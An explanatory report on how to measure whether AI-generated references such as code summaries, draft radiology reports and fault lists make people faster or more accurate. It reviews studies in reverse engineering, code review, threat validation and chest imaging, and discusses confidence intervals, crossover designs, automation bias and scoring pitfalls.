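# Do AI-generated reference artefacts speed up and improve human work?

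## What an AI-generated reference is and what counts as help

An AI-generated reference is material that an AI model has made and that a person consults, edits or checks while remaining responsible for the result. For example, a security analyst may have to explain what an unfamiliar program does when only the compiled file, the version that a computer runs, is available. Compiling removes the programmer's comments and most of the names, so the analyst normally has to work out the program's meaning one function at a time (a function is a block of code that does one job). This is called reverse engineering. If a language model has added a short summary above each function, such as "decodes a message" or "checks a password", those summaries are the reference. The analyst still has to write the explanation and is responsible for it.

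*Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues, surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. Of these, 63.7% reported using function summaries, more than any other feature. One expert in the experiment that followed called the models "a hit or miss on usefulness, but low effort to read". It is harder to say whether such summaries make analysts faster or more accurate, because the answer depends on what the analysts received and what counts as an improvement.

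### What sets a reference apart

Live assistance means access to a model that the person can question during the task. Many studies mix it with references because the two are similar, but people spend their time differently with each. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people small everyday tasks, such as sums and simple questions, and timed the stages of working with a chatbot. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, and dealing with the response took 37.6. A summary prepared in advance removes the prompting and waiting, leaving only the reading, but the reader can't ask what a puzzling sentence means. A study in which chat saved no time is therefore weak evidence about ready-made summaries. If chat helped a great deal, some of the benefit may have come from the follow-up questions.

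*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) tested both arrangements with ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar. The task was code review, the routine check of a colleague's changes before they go into the product. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a review up front for one set of changes and answered only when asked for the other. In interviews, developers generally preferred the up-front review, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, while some wanted the on-demand version for code they knew well. The study gave no timings to support these preferences. The up-front version also let developers ask further questions, and such mixtures are common. Basque and colleagues' analysts requested each summary with a click and also had a chat box. *REx86* (Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a pure reference by placing the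 model's comments in the file before the analysts opened it, though it offered a chat as well.

One can also hand the whole task to an agent, a model that works through it with software tools and no human help. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave Basque and colleagues' two programs to nine models. The best three (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) came within one point out of seven of the top human analysts or did better. This makes AI alone, where the model's output is taken as the final answer, a relevant comparison, though older studies could often ignore it. If AI alone does as well as a person with a reference, spending the person's time needs some other justification.

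The last related category is documentation that people write. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) describes a small experiment in which each of 11 participants did three tasks with a project's original code descriptions and three with descriptions from an AI tool named Documentary. Participants found the generated descriptions more helpful for understanding and changing the code, but differences in confidence and in how easy the tasks felt were not statistically significant. Every task came with documentation, so the experiment compares how useful people found the two kinds but doesn't measure how much either helps compared with having none.

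### Drafts, summaries and lists of faults

The references in the studies ahead fall into three kinds, and each shifts the work in its own way.

When AI supplies a draft, the person edits it instead of writing from scratch. In the hospital trial reported in *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists received chest X-ray reports from a model named Janus-Pro-CXR and changed them as needed, while a comparison group wrote their own. A radiologist given a draft must compare each statement with the image and look for anything the draft left out. Checking for omissions means reading the whole image, so a radiologist who does it properly saves time mostly on the writing.

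Summaries and labels take over some of the searching and first interpretation, and the more they contain, the more they take over. Radiologists in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) remarked that a bare label such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) saved them almost nothing, since they still had to find the abnormality and describe it. With the model's written reasoning and a pre-filled report, which is a draft rather than a label, the average time on abnormal cases fell from about 5.5 minutes to about 2.5. Readers can check a summary against the code or image it describes, but this is easy to skip because believing the summary is quicker.

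A list of suspected faults points a person to places that may need attention, but the person still has to judge every entry, and false alarms take time to dismiss and yield nothing. Even a perfect list takes time to check. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave professional developers a review naming every fault that the researchers had planted in a program. The developers saved no time compared with working by hand, because they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. The list also leaves the rest of the program unsearched, so someone has to decide whether to search it.

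### Four outcomes that can come apart

Completion time is the simplest outcome to measure, provided it includes the time spent checking the AI's output. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) timed radiologists from opening a case to signing the report. This is about right, because timing only until the draft appeared would measure the model's speed rather than the radiologist's.

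To measure accuracy, researchers need a ground truth, the answers against which they score people's work. Lea and colleagues wrote their own specimen of malicious software so that they would know what it did. When researchers can't build the answer into the task, they rely on expert judgement. Acosta and colleagues, for example, asked an independent radiologist to count the clinically significant errors in each signed report. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that generative AI reliably speeds up professional writing but has a mixed effect on quality, which studies that report only time would miss.

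Perceived speed-up is the time people believe the AI saves them, which can be far from the measured saving. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study predicted that a chatbot would save 55.7 seconds per task, but a separate group who did the tasks saved 7.5 seconds. Other studies ask people after the task how much time they think they saved.

Effort is how hard the work is on the person doing it. A claim that AI reduces effort should name the measure used, because different measures can disagree. Researchers usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire filled in after the task. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) added a behavioural measure. Twenty students read short Java programs with and without Google's Gemini chatbot, and pressed a button each time a small motor buzzed against their shoulder or arm, which happened every few seconds.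 Slower presses suggest a higher mental workload. Presses were 11.2% slower with the chatbot, but the students' ratings of their workload did not change significantly. Yu and colleagues' participants reported clearly less effort with AI (1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale), although the time they saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

An invented example compares the four. Suppose one group of analysts must explain a program of twenty functions, and a second group does the same with summaries written by a model. Fourteen of the summaries are right and six are wrong. On average, the second group catches one of the six wrong summaries.

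| Outcome (group average) | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Functions explained correctly | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Time the analysts believe they saved | – | 30 minutes |
| Effort, rated from 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |

With the summaries, the analysts finished twenty minutes sooner but got two fewer answers right, and they overestimated the time saved by half. Whether that counts as help depends on how the explanations are used. If a colleague later spends fifteen minutes repairing each wrong one, the job takes 105 minutes without the summaries and 115 with them. If an explanation only has to show whether the program deserves a closer look, the time saved may be worth the extra errors. Combining the outcomes into one score does not settle this. Basque and colleagues divide an analyst's score by the minutes taken, and by that measure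 the summaries appear to improve performance by about a third.

Real results show the same split. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers changing an existing system finished in about 632 seconds with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and 1,282 seconds without it, a 50.7% reduction. There was no matching gain in how well they understood the code. Copilot gave them live assistance, but the split between speed and understanding doesn't depend on the chat.

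Acemoglu (2025) argues in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that economists can estimate AI's effect on a whole economy from measurements of single tasks, by multiplying the fraction of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cut costs by 10% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by roughly 0.5%. Using the task-level estimates then available, the working-paper version puts the productivity gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years. Newer measurements could change that figure, and even soundly measured gains on tasks may not carry through to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in coding tasks had translated only partly into shipped software.

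### Telling an effect from chance

People who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't, for example by being quicker, keener or more desperate. Randomisation lets chance decide who gets the reference, so these differences tend to even out as the groups grow. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, an experiment on live assistance, Brosch, Langer and colleagues randomly assigned 673 German IT apprentices to work with or without ChatGPT.

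The group without AI is the unaided condition, and the resources it is given affect what a study measures. Brosch and colleagues' unaided apprentices had no internet access, as in their vocational examinations. ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, but an ordinary web search might have produced some of that gain. Acosta and colleagues' unaided radiologists started from a standard template for a normal scan, as many radiologists already do. Their study therefore measures what an AI draft adds to a template, which is a harder test than comparing the draft with a blank page.

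Any result from a limited number of people depends partly on chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured effect, calculated so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect if the study were repeated many times. If the twenty-minute saving in the invented example has an interval from 8 to 32 minutes, the saving is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If the accuracy loss of two functions has an interval from a loss of five to a gain of one, the data are consistent with both a serious loss and no loss.

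A significance test turns the same uncertainty into a yes-or-no answer. Researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one they found if there were no effect, and by convention call the result significant if it is below 0.05. Among Lea and colleagues' students, 53% worked out the malicious program's purpose with comments from a specially trained model, against 31% with comments from the ordinary version of that model. The p-value was 0.189, so the difference was not significant. Even if the two sets of comments were equally useful, about one in five such experiments would show a gap at least this large in the expected direction. The groups were small, and the result only hints that the specially trained model's comments were more useful.

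A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that two conditions are equal. White and colleagues' students scored 3.22 out of 4 on comprehension with AI and 3.23 without it, but many scores were near the maximum, which left little room for a benefit to appear. White and colleagues therefore claim only that they found no evidence of a benefit. To support a claim of "no worse", researchers have to set a margin and test against it. Doria and colleagues did this for their agents by testing whether the data ruled out a shortfall of more than one point.

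A list of faults needs two measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that are reported. If a program has sixteen faults and a reviewer reports ten, of which eight are real, precision is 80% and recall is 50%. Precision alone is not enough because a reviewer who reports a single real fault scores 100% while missing the other fifteen.

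### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output over one's own correct judgement or other available evidence. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The suggestions were only presented as coming from an AI system, so the figures show how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

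Anchoring happens when a suggestion people see first influences the answer they give afterwards, whether or not the suggestion is wrong. A developer at WirelessCar worried about getting "a bit colored" by the model's list of improvements and missing something else. Tufano and colleagues saw anchoring in their recordings: reviewers who started from a generated review mostly kept to the places it mentioned, while those working by hand commented on widely varying parts of the code.

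One remedy is to have people commit to a provisional answer before they see the machine's. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier experiments which found that this reduces reliance on wrong recommendations, while people who see the recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident. The remedy works better for a label or a list of faults, which a person can consult at the end, than for a draft, because a radiologist who has already written the report has little use for a draft of it.

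## Setting up a fair test

A fair test of an AI-generated reference compares people who have the reference with people who don't, on otherwise identical work. Researchers must decide what the second group gets instead, who goes into which group, and how to measure time and mistakes. A poor decision on any of these can create an apparent benefit or hide a real one.

Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, planned an experiment that is a good example of a fair test. Security analysts list the ways someone might attack a system, then decide which threats are real. To find out how much material helps with that decision, Mbaka and Tuma planned to compare no extra material, advice from a language model, and the same kind of advice plus a data flow diagram, which shows how data moves through the system. They published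 the plan as a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the method before the researchers collect the main data. Committing to an analysis in advance prevents researchers from choosing one later because it makes the results look better.

### The threat-validation pilot and its sequel

Mbaka and Tuma first ran a pilot with 41 master's students, who had four and a half hours of training beforehand. The pilot had a fourth group, which got the diagram but no advice. Every student read descriptions of two routine jobs: updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Each description came with five real threats and five bogus ones, and the students had to pick out the real ones. The groups with advice asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo about the threats.

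The table gives the average per student. The last column adds the real threats accepted to the bogus threats rejected.

| Material | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Advice and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with advice accepted more threats, both real and false. Advice alone raised recall from 74% to 94% and lowered precision from about 70% to 67%, which left the total almost unchanged. Students with both advice and a diagram did barely better than chance. If Mbaka and Tuma had counted only the real threats that students found, advice would have looked like a clear success.

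With about ten students in each group, these figures are only weak evidence. All the students with advice took the model's first answer, and they also knew less about security than the rest. Of the 21, ten were novices and only two had hands-on experience. Randomisation often fails to even out such differences in groups this small. The extra false alarms could therefore come from the model's mistakes, from students who were less able to spot them, or from both. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models, so the study's design is more useful today than its error rates.

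For the main study, Mbaka and Tuma planned to recruit professionals and drop the diagram-only group. They would compare the group given no material with the two groups given advice, taken together, and then compare those two groups with each other. Fixing two comparisons in advance makes a chance finding less likely than testing every possible pair. They dropped the diagram-only group because the diagram had seemed to make little difference, but the pilot only weakly supports that. Students without a diagram accepted more real threats (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). Without a diagram-only group, researchers who got a poor result for advice plus diagram couldn't tell whether the diagram was unhelpful on its own or only when combined with the advice.

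*Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep Dive* (Mbaka, 2025), a set of conference slides, gives the headline results of what appears to be the full experiment, which had four groups after all. Having some material was no better than having none, and having more was no better than having some. Mbaka also reported that diagrams and language models were equivalent. The slides contain no scores, group sizes or margins, so "no better" could mean either that the data ruled out a useful gain or that the experiment failed to detect one. *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment with 98 students, in which a data flow diagram had no significant effect on validation when students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. The figures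 missing from the slides may be in Mbaka's doctoral thesis, whose defence is listed for 7 September 2026 in Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's calendar entry *PhD defence W.B. Mbaka* (2026).

### What the comparison group receives

The most useful comparison is usually with what people would use without the reference. If analysts now work from a bare list of threats, the comparison group should get that list. If they would otherwise start from a template, the group should get the template, as the radiologists in Acosta and colleagues' study did.

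A study can also give the comparison group a reference written by a person. This tests whether the AI version is a good enough substitute, and it helps separate the benefit of AI material from the benefit of having any material at all. The study should then count the hours spent writing the human version.

AI alone is the easiest comparison to run, since it needs no participants. Mbaka and Tuma could have asked GPT-3.5 about each of the twenty threats and marked its answers against the same key. This would have been informative because their students accepted the model's first advice. If the model had scored 14.7 by itself, the students would have added nothing to its score.

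The time saved also depends on the participants' skill. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested RADIANT, a pipeline of language-model agents that turns a structured list of requirements into technical models of a system. Six people produced models of an autonomous underwater vehicle, once by hand and once by checking and lightly editing the pipeline's output. For one model, they described the vehicle's behaviour in RoboChart, a specialised notation, after a short tutorial. By hand, this took 200 to 240 minutes for the three novices in formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software) and 117 to 130 minutes for the three experienced participants. With the pipeline, everyone took 15 minutes or less. The novices' larger saving seems to include the time they would have spent learning the notation.

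Some members of the comparison group may secretly use AI they aren't supposed to have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours or pick up AI-derived information from others in the study. Suppose a reference cuts a 60-minute task to 40 minutes, and a fifth of the unaided group secretly uses something just as good. The unaided group's average drops to 56 minutes, and the measured saving shrinks from 20 minutes to 16. Supervised sessions and screen recordings reduce the problem. Removing participants who did this from the analysis afterwards is riskier, because they may be the ones who found the task hardest.

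### Randomising people, teams or tasks

Mbaka and Tuma randomised people, which is the simplest design and suits a single session. In a workplace where everyone handles dozens of similar tasks, researchers can instead randomise the tasks, tossing a coin for each one and supplying the reference only on heads. Each person then works both with and without the reference. The researchers should define each task before the toss, or people may move difficult work into the tasks where they expect help. They also need a rule for abandoned tasks, because excluding only the hard unaided ones would make unaided work look faster than it is.

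Neither method works well when colleagues share what they learn. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to choose the unit of randomisation based on how participants affect one another. If analysts share summaries within their team, each team should be randomly assigned to work with or without the reference.

Randomising teams yields less information per person than randomising individuals, because members of a team tend to resemble each other. The usual correction divides the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the team size and *r* is the correlation between members' results. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, so 100 people provide about as much information as 56 who work separately.

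### Crossover designs and what carries over

In a crossover design, each participant works both with and without the reference, on different tasks and in varied order. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill between participants, which are often bigger than the effect researchers are looking for.

The order in which analysts work with and without the reference matters because people improve with practice. Suppose explaining a program takes an analyst 60 minutes, a reference saves 20, and practice on one program saves 10 on the next. If everyone explains one program unaided and then another with the reference, the average times are 60 and 30 minutes, so the reference appears to save 30. If half the analysts start with the reference instead, the unaided times are 60 and 50, which average 55, and the aided times are 40 and 30, which average 35. The difference is the true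 saving of 20 minutes.

Even when the order is varied, one condition can change how people perform in the next, which is called a carry-over effect. Suppose the analysts who start with the reference also learn from it how such programs work, and this saves them a further 8 minutes when they go on to work unaided. The unaided times become 60 and 42, and the measured saving falls to 16 minutes. In drug trials, researchers deal with this by waiting for the drug to leave the body, a period known as a washout. A gap of a couple of weeks may help radiologists forget particular images, but it won't reliably make people forget a technique. Researchers can instead use only the first tasks (60 minutes against 40 here), but they then lose half the data and can no longer compare people with themselves.

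*Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found that only about 3% included carry-over in their statistical analysis. The sample came from papers that cited a well-known guide to these problems, so the field as a whole probably does worse. The guide recommends a linear mixed model, which estimates the effect of the treatment alongside the effects of practice, order and differences between people.

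Two studies of AI modelling tools show how a crossover can go wrong. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Use Case Model Generation from Software Requirements*, Eisenreich, Friedlaender and Wagner (2025) asked five professional software engineers to draw up use case models, which set out who uses a system and for what. Each engineer made one by hand and another with a tool built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The tool proposed the users, then the uses, then a finished diagram, and the engineer could correct its output along the way. Average time fell by about 60%, from 17.5 minutes to 7.1. But everyone did the manual task first, so the saving includes any benefit from practice. Eisenreich and colleagues acknowledge this and doubt that practice explains the whole difference. They are probably right, since practice would have to more than halve the time after a single attempt, but their data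 can't show how much of the saving came from practice.

Wei and colleagues varied the order but used the same underwater vehicle both times. Participants who started with the pipeline had seen finished models before they built their own, while those who started by hand already knew the vehicle well when they reviewed the pipeline's version. These effects bias the result in opposite directions, but they may not cancel. Using a second vehicle of similar difficulty would have avoided much of this bias.

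### The same reference for everyone, or one each

If all participants receive the same reference, researchers can check it for mistakes beforehand and know exactly which ones people had a chance to catch. They can also plant mistakes. But the result then concerns only one text, and the same model might have written a better or worse one on another run.

When participants generate their own output, the result reflects that variation, but it also depends on how well they write prompts. Mbaka and Tuma gave students the details of each threat and had them ask GPT-3.5 about it in their own words, which counts as live assistance under this report's definitions. To test a reference instead, researchers could ask the model about each threat once and print the answer beside it. A sensible compromise is to generate several versions with the same model and settings, mark them all, and distribute them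 at random. The results would then show how much it matters which version a participant receives.

The model must stay the same throughout the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends pinning the model version, because a provider may update the model partway through. Without pinning, participants tested in March and in May could receive help of different quality under the same product name.

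### How many participants

The number needed depends on how much people vary and how small an effect would still matter. For two separate groups, a common approximation is

*n* ≈ 16 × (*s* / *d*)²

where *n* is the number of people in each group, *s* is the standard deviation of their times (a measure of spread) and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level if the true difference is *d*. When times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, detecting a 20-minute saving takes 16 people per group. Detecting a 10-minute saving takes 64, because halving the effect quadruples the number.

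If each person's two times have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover needs about 34 people in total instead of the 128. The median experiment in Frattini and colleagues' review had 21 participants. Under the same assumptions, a crossover with 21 people would reliably detect a saving of about 13 minutes but would usually miss one of 5 minutes.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would raise the required sample size by about 70%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of this kind should not pursue statistical power at all. It says regulators and designers rarely face a single yes-or-no decision, and that a rich description of how people work with AI is more useful to them. This makes sense for an early study, when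 researchers don't yet know what participants will do with the material, but it doesn't help a manager decide whether a claimed 20% saving is real. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to state which effects their study had the power to detect, which both sides could accept.

A study of five people can show that a large difference exists between two sessions, but it can't estimate the size of that difference precisely. All five engineers in Eisenreich and colleagues' study were faster with the tool, by between 7 and 16 minutes. The researchers used a paired t-test, which divides the average difference within each person by the uncertainty in that average, and got t = 6.05 with a p-value of 0.0037. Chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent pattern. The 95% confidence interval for the average saving, calculated from their published times, runs from about 6 to 15 minutes. The low p-value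 doesn't rule out the practice effect, because practice would also make people consistently faster.

A test with five people can show much less about quality. Eisenreich and colleagues scored each model with F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. The average rose from 0.79 to 0.86, and they concluded that quality was comparable. But the interval for the change, again calculated from the published scores, runs from a loss of about 0.11 to a gain of about 0.25, so the tool could have made the models noticeably worse or much better.

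### When the clock starts and stops

The timing should cover both the work the reference adds and the work it removes. The added work includes writing prompts, waiting for output, and reading, checking and correcting it. Time spent preparing the reference in advance should be recorded separately, because how much it matters depends on how many people use the reference. Suppose preparation takes 30 minutes and the reference saves each reader 20 minutes. A single reader would mean a net loss of 10 minutes, but ten readers would each save 17 minutes once the preparation time is divided among them.

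Leaving out a step that both conditions share can also distort the result. Eisenreich and colleagues didn't time the first reading of the requirements, because reading speed varies between people. This doesn't change the number of minutes saved, but it inflates the percentage. If the first reading took five minutes in each condition, the full times would be 22.5 and 12.1 minutes, and the reduction would be 46% instead of 60%.

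Wei and colleagues left out a larger step. They gave participants a finished requirement model, the structured list from which the pipeline generates everything else. Writing this list is the only part of their method that people must do by hand, and it works best when it follows conventions such as capital letters for general concepts and quotation marks for specific instances. Manual work took 278 to 510 minutes per person and review took 20 to 42, a reduction of 10 to 15 times, but these figures exclude the time spent writing the requirements. If that took two days, the reduction for the whole project would be far smaller.

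Researchers also need to decide when participants should stop. Eisenreich and colleagues told the engineers to continue until they were satisfied. This is realistic, but people may be satisfied sooner when a tool gives them something that looks complete, so part of the time saved could come from skipped checks. Researchers could instead give everyone the same amount of time and compare the quality of the work. In their pilot, Mbaka and Tuma only asked students whether they had enough time, and 30 of the 41 agreed that they did. Anyone who uses this design to study speed would have to add a timer.

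### Scoring the answers

Scorers should not know which answers came from people with the reference, because their opinions of AI may bias their scores in either direction. Hiding the group label is often not enough, because generated text can have a recognisable layout or phrasing. Researchers can put all the answers into one format, shuffle them, and ask scorers after scoring to guess which group each came from. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

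Mbaka and Tuma avoided much of this by having students choose between real and bogus, so scorers had nothing to judge. Four researchers made those judgements beforehand, when they helped build or check the answer key. In one bogus threat, an outsider submits code to a GitHub repository. It counts as bogus because the owner can turn on rules that block this. A student who assumed the owner hadn't done so could reasonably call the threat real and lose a mark. Disputes like this are a good reason to test the key on experts who didn't help write it.

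Researchers can also take the answer key from outside the experiment. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses AzureGoat and Vulnerable Bank Application, two programs built with deliberate security holes, and measures how many of the known holes a list of threats covers. This relies less on the experimenters' opinions. But coverage is a form of recall, and a list that named every conceivable attack would score very well, so researchers still have to count false alarms.

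When answers do need judgement, at least two people should score a sample independently. Raw agreement can mislead if nearly all the answers are correct, since two careless scorers who passed everything would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa, a popular statistic, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each scorer uses each mark, and dividing by the largest possible improvement on chance. Frattini and colleagues checked their own scoring with Bennett's S instead, because kappa becomes unreliable when one mark is much more common than the others. Bennett's S assumes that every mark is equally likely by chance.

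An invented example shows how far kappa and S can differ. Two scorers mark 100 answers. Both pass 92, both fail 2, and they disagree on 6, with each failing 3 that the other passed. They agree on 94% of answers, but kappa is only 0.37, while S is 0.88. Kappa is low because the scorers agreed on just 2 of the 8 answers that at least one of them failed. If the purpose of the study is to count errors, those 8 matter most. Publishing the four counts lets readers see this weakness. A third scorer, who also doesn't know which group each answer came from, can then settle the disagreements.

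### Why score per minute misleads

Dividing a quality score by the time taken can favour a reference that makes work faster but worse, because time can fall much further than quality usually does. If a reference halves the time, the ratio goes up even if the score drops by nearly half.

For two of the five engineers in Eisenreich and colleagues' study, F1 per minute rose even though F1 fell. One engineer scored an F1 of 0.91 in 14.2 minutes by hand and 0.82 in 4.8 minutes with the tool. The model made with the tool had lower precision and recall, but F1 per minute rose from 0.06 to 0.17. The other engineer's F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.80, and a third of the use cases listed with the tool were not in the answer key, but F1 per minute rose by a factor of 2.5.

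Score per minute also rewards people for not checking. Suppose an unaided analyst explains 17 of 20 functions correctly in an hour, and another submits a model's summaries after two minutes without reading them, and 14 are correct. The second analyst's score per minute is about 25 times higher. Researchers should report time and accuracy separately. If they need a single verdict, they can set a minimum accuracy before the study starts and compare times only among the conditions that reach it.

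### Whose accuracy is it?

Even separate figures can mislead if they don't measure the participants' work. Wei and colleagues report accuracies of 77% to 96% for models made by hand and 93% to 97% for models made with the pipeline. They state that the second range reflects the pipeline's performance, not the participants'. Everyone reviewed output from the same language model (DeepSeek-V4), working from the same requirements, and made only light edits.

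The six scores with AI are therefore close to being one result repeated six times. Recruiting sixty people would have given a better estimate of how long review takes, but hardly a better one of accuracy. The scores also don't show that the review was worth doing, because a participant who approved everything without reading it would have scored about the same and saved another half an hour.

Review would matter most when the pipeline went wrong, which it sometimes did. When Wei and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pipeline failed to build a valid system model in all ten runs. Their experiment with people does not show whether reviewers would have repaired such failures, or how long that would have taken. To find out, researchers can score the generated files before and after each person's review. A rise from 80% to 95% would be due to the reviewer, while a score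 that stayed at 95% would suggest that the model's output did not need review.

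## Drafts that people edit, such as radiology reports

Much of the evidence on AI-written drafts comes from radiology. Reporting software records when a radiologist opens and signs each case, and other radiologists can score the finished report against the same images.

### Where a draft saves time and where it costs time

Working from a draft means reading it, checking it against the images, correcting it and adding what is missing. The radiologist still has to inspect the images, so if that takes as long as before, then

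time saved = *w* − *r* − *kc*

where *w* is the time needed to write the report from scratch, *r* is the time spent reading the draft, *k* is the number of corrections and additions, and *c* is the time each one takes. Suppose writing takes 80 seconds, reading the draft takes 20 and each correction takes 15. A perfect draft saves a minute, one that needs four corrections saves nothing, and anything worse makes the radiologist slower.

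The formula also implies a limit on how much time a draft can save. If inspecting the images takes 100 seconds and the whole job takes 180 seconds without a draft, even a perfect draft cuts the total by only a third. A bigger saving means that the inspection got shorter too. This may be fine, because a good draft can point the radiologist to the right place sooner, but times alone can't rule out that the radiologist stopped looking once the images seemed to match the text.

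Recent drafts often need little correction. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists judged reports by the model MAIRA-X alongside radiologists' original reports. They found no critical error in 95.4% of the model's reports and 97.0% of the originals. Someone editing drafts of this quality would encounter a critical error in about one in 22 reports, so most checks would change nothing important and would be tempting to skip.

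### Why three readers cannot rule out harm

The pilot study by Acosta and colleagues tested drafts with known errors. One qualified radiologist and two trainees each reported on 20 chest CT scans (X-ray images of the body in slices), half from a standard template and half from a draft. GPT-4 wrote the drafts by inserting findings from the original reports into a template, so no model interpreted the scans. In half the cases, it also introduced one to three errors, such as a false finding or an omission. The drafts without these errors were therefore probably better than those a model would have produced from the scans.

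The median reporting time fell 24%, from 573 seconds to 435 (p = 0.003). Much of this reduction came from one reader, whose mean time fell from 717 seconds to 398. Another reader's mean fell from 361 to 322. The third reader's mean rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds even though their median fell slightly, which suggests that a few drafts slowed that reader down a lot.

The signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 with templates, or roughly 8 errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29. The difference was not statistically significant. A 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.45 fewer errors per report with drafts to 0.24 more, which would be an increase of more than 60%.

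Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 59 reports as independent when only three people wrote them. If one radiologist in five trusted drafts too much, about half of all three-reader studies would include no such radiologist. Rare mistakes are also easy to miss. If drafts caused a dangerous error in one report out of 100, a set of 30 reports would contain no such error about three times in four.

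Acosta and colleagues describe their study as a pilot and call for a large trial with real AI drafts. They don't report how many of the planted errors the readers removed, which would have been the most direct test of how well the readers checked the drafts. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI, and one of those four co-founded it.

### Drafts in routine hospital work

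In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with real drafts from Janus-Pro-CXR, the chest X-ray model mentioned earlier, which can run on a laptop. They randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without its drafts. Each group produced one report for each of 296 patients, and five experienced radiologists scored the reports out of five.

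Average quality was 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without them, and agreement with the reference report was 4.30 and 4.14. Average time fell 18.3%, from 147.6 seconds to 120.6. The juniors' edits also improved the drafts. Most of the experts preferred the model's unedited reports to those of unaided juniors in only 30.4% of cases, but preferred the edited drafts in 54.3%.

The agreement score may be too high, because a senior radiologist produced each reference report by revising the junior's report, and wording or findings from the draft could have carried over. The analysis also treats the 296 pairs of reports as independent, although only ten radiologists wrote each set. If results from the same radiologist have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction for clustering reduces the 296 reports to the equivalent of about 77 independent ones. The interval for the time saved, which Bai and colleagues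 give as 19 to 35 seconds, would then be about twice as wide but would still exclude zero. Timing ended before the senior review, so any effect on the senior's time is unknown.

The diagnoses changed as well, which matters more to patients than the 27 seconds. Juniors with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for juniors without them. Both groups saw the same patients, so differences in illness can't explain the gap of about 48 people. Bai and colleagues think the drafts made juniors confident enough to turn a "possible" finding into a definite one. But they had no independent test for pneumonia, so the extra diagnoses could be cases that unaided juniors missed, false alarms, or both.

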